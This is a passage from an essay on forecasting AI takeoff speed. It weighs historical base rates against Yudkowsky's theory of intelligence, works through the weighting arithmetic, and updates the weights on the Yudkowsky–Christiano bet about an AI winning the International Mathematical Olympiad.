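| 0.5 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 13.5% | 10.5% | 8% |

The last column uses a different rule, which raises each set of odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. That rule suits two imperfect estimates of the same thing. The plain average fits this dispute better, because either AI has the special feature that Yudkowsky describes or it behaves like other technologies, and the forecaster doesn't know which. In that average, the weight on the model is the probability that Yudkowsky's account of intelligence is correct.

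Read this way, the formula limits both low and high forecasts. A forecaster who ends up at 5% can't give more than a 5.6% chance to a model that predicts a jump with 90% probability, even if the historical rate is zero, because 5.6% × 90% is already 5%. Shah said that his low figures ignored the possibility that his whole way of thinking was mistaken, and this calculation shows how much that omission can matter. If the historical rate is 5%, a forecaster who gives history a weight of 0.1 can't go above 90.5%, even if the model predicts a jump with certainty.

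The formula also counts history twice if the model's 90% came from starting at 5% and updating. A forecaster who reached 90% that way has already taken the historical record into account and should not average it in again. Yudkowsky says he makes little use of base rates, so the average is appropriate for him.

When the two approaches give different probabilities to an event and it happens, a forecaster can update the weights by multiplying each one by the probability its approach gave, then rescaling both to add up to 1. Yudkowsky and Christiano found few such events, because both expect steady growth until shortly before the end. They eventually bet on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores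 in July 2025. If Yudkowsky's approach had given this result 16% and Christiano's 8%, equal weights of 0.5 would become 0.67 and 0.33. A forecaster who started with a weight of 0.1 on Yudkowsky's approach would need six or seven independent results like this one to reach 0.9. The bet is also only loosely related to the speed of takeoff, since an AI can win the contest early even if progress is smooth.

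The rest of the record is mixed. Christiano reckons that Go programs improved about ten years ahead of schedule, and Yudkowsky feels that events have been even less gradual than he expected when he argued with Hanson. But the long stretch between village idiot and Einstein counts against Yudkowsky, and Collier points out that he was sceptical for years about neural networks, the technology that has brought the progress since. Moving from equal weights to 0.9 for either side takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 9, and neither side has it.

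A better test would take past cases where people had both a historical trend and a detailed theory, and compare the forecasts. The theory would be more accurate for nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. It would be wrong about the 1987 superconductor, which theorists had thought impossible, although the jump couldn't have been predicted from the trend either. Trends would be more accurate for most of the start-ups whose founders had a convincing story. Someone who gives history a weight of 0.1 has to show that our understanding of intelligence is more like nuclear physics in 1940 than like a founder's business plan, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that we don't know what carried humans over the threshold.
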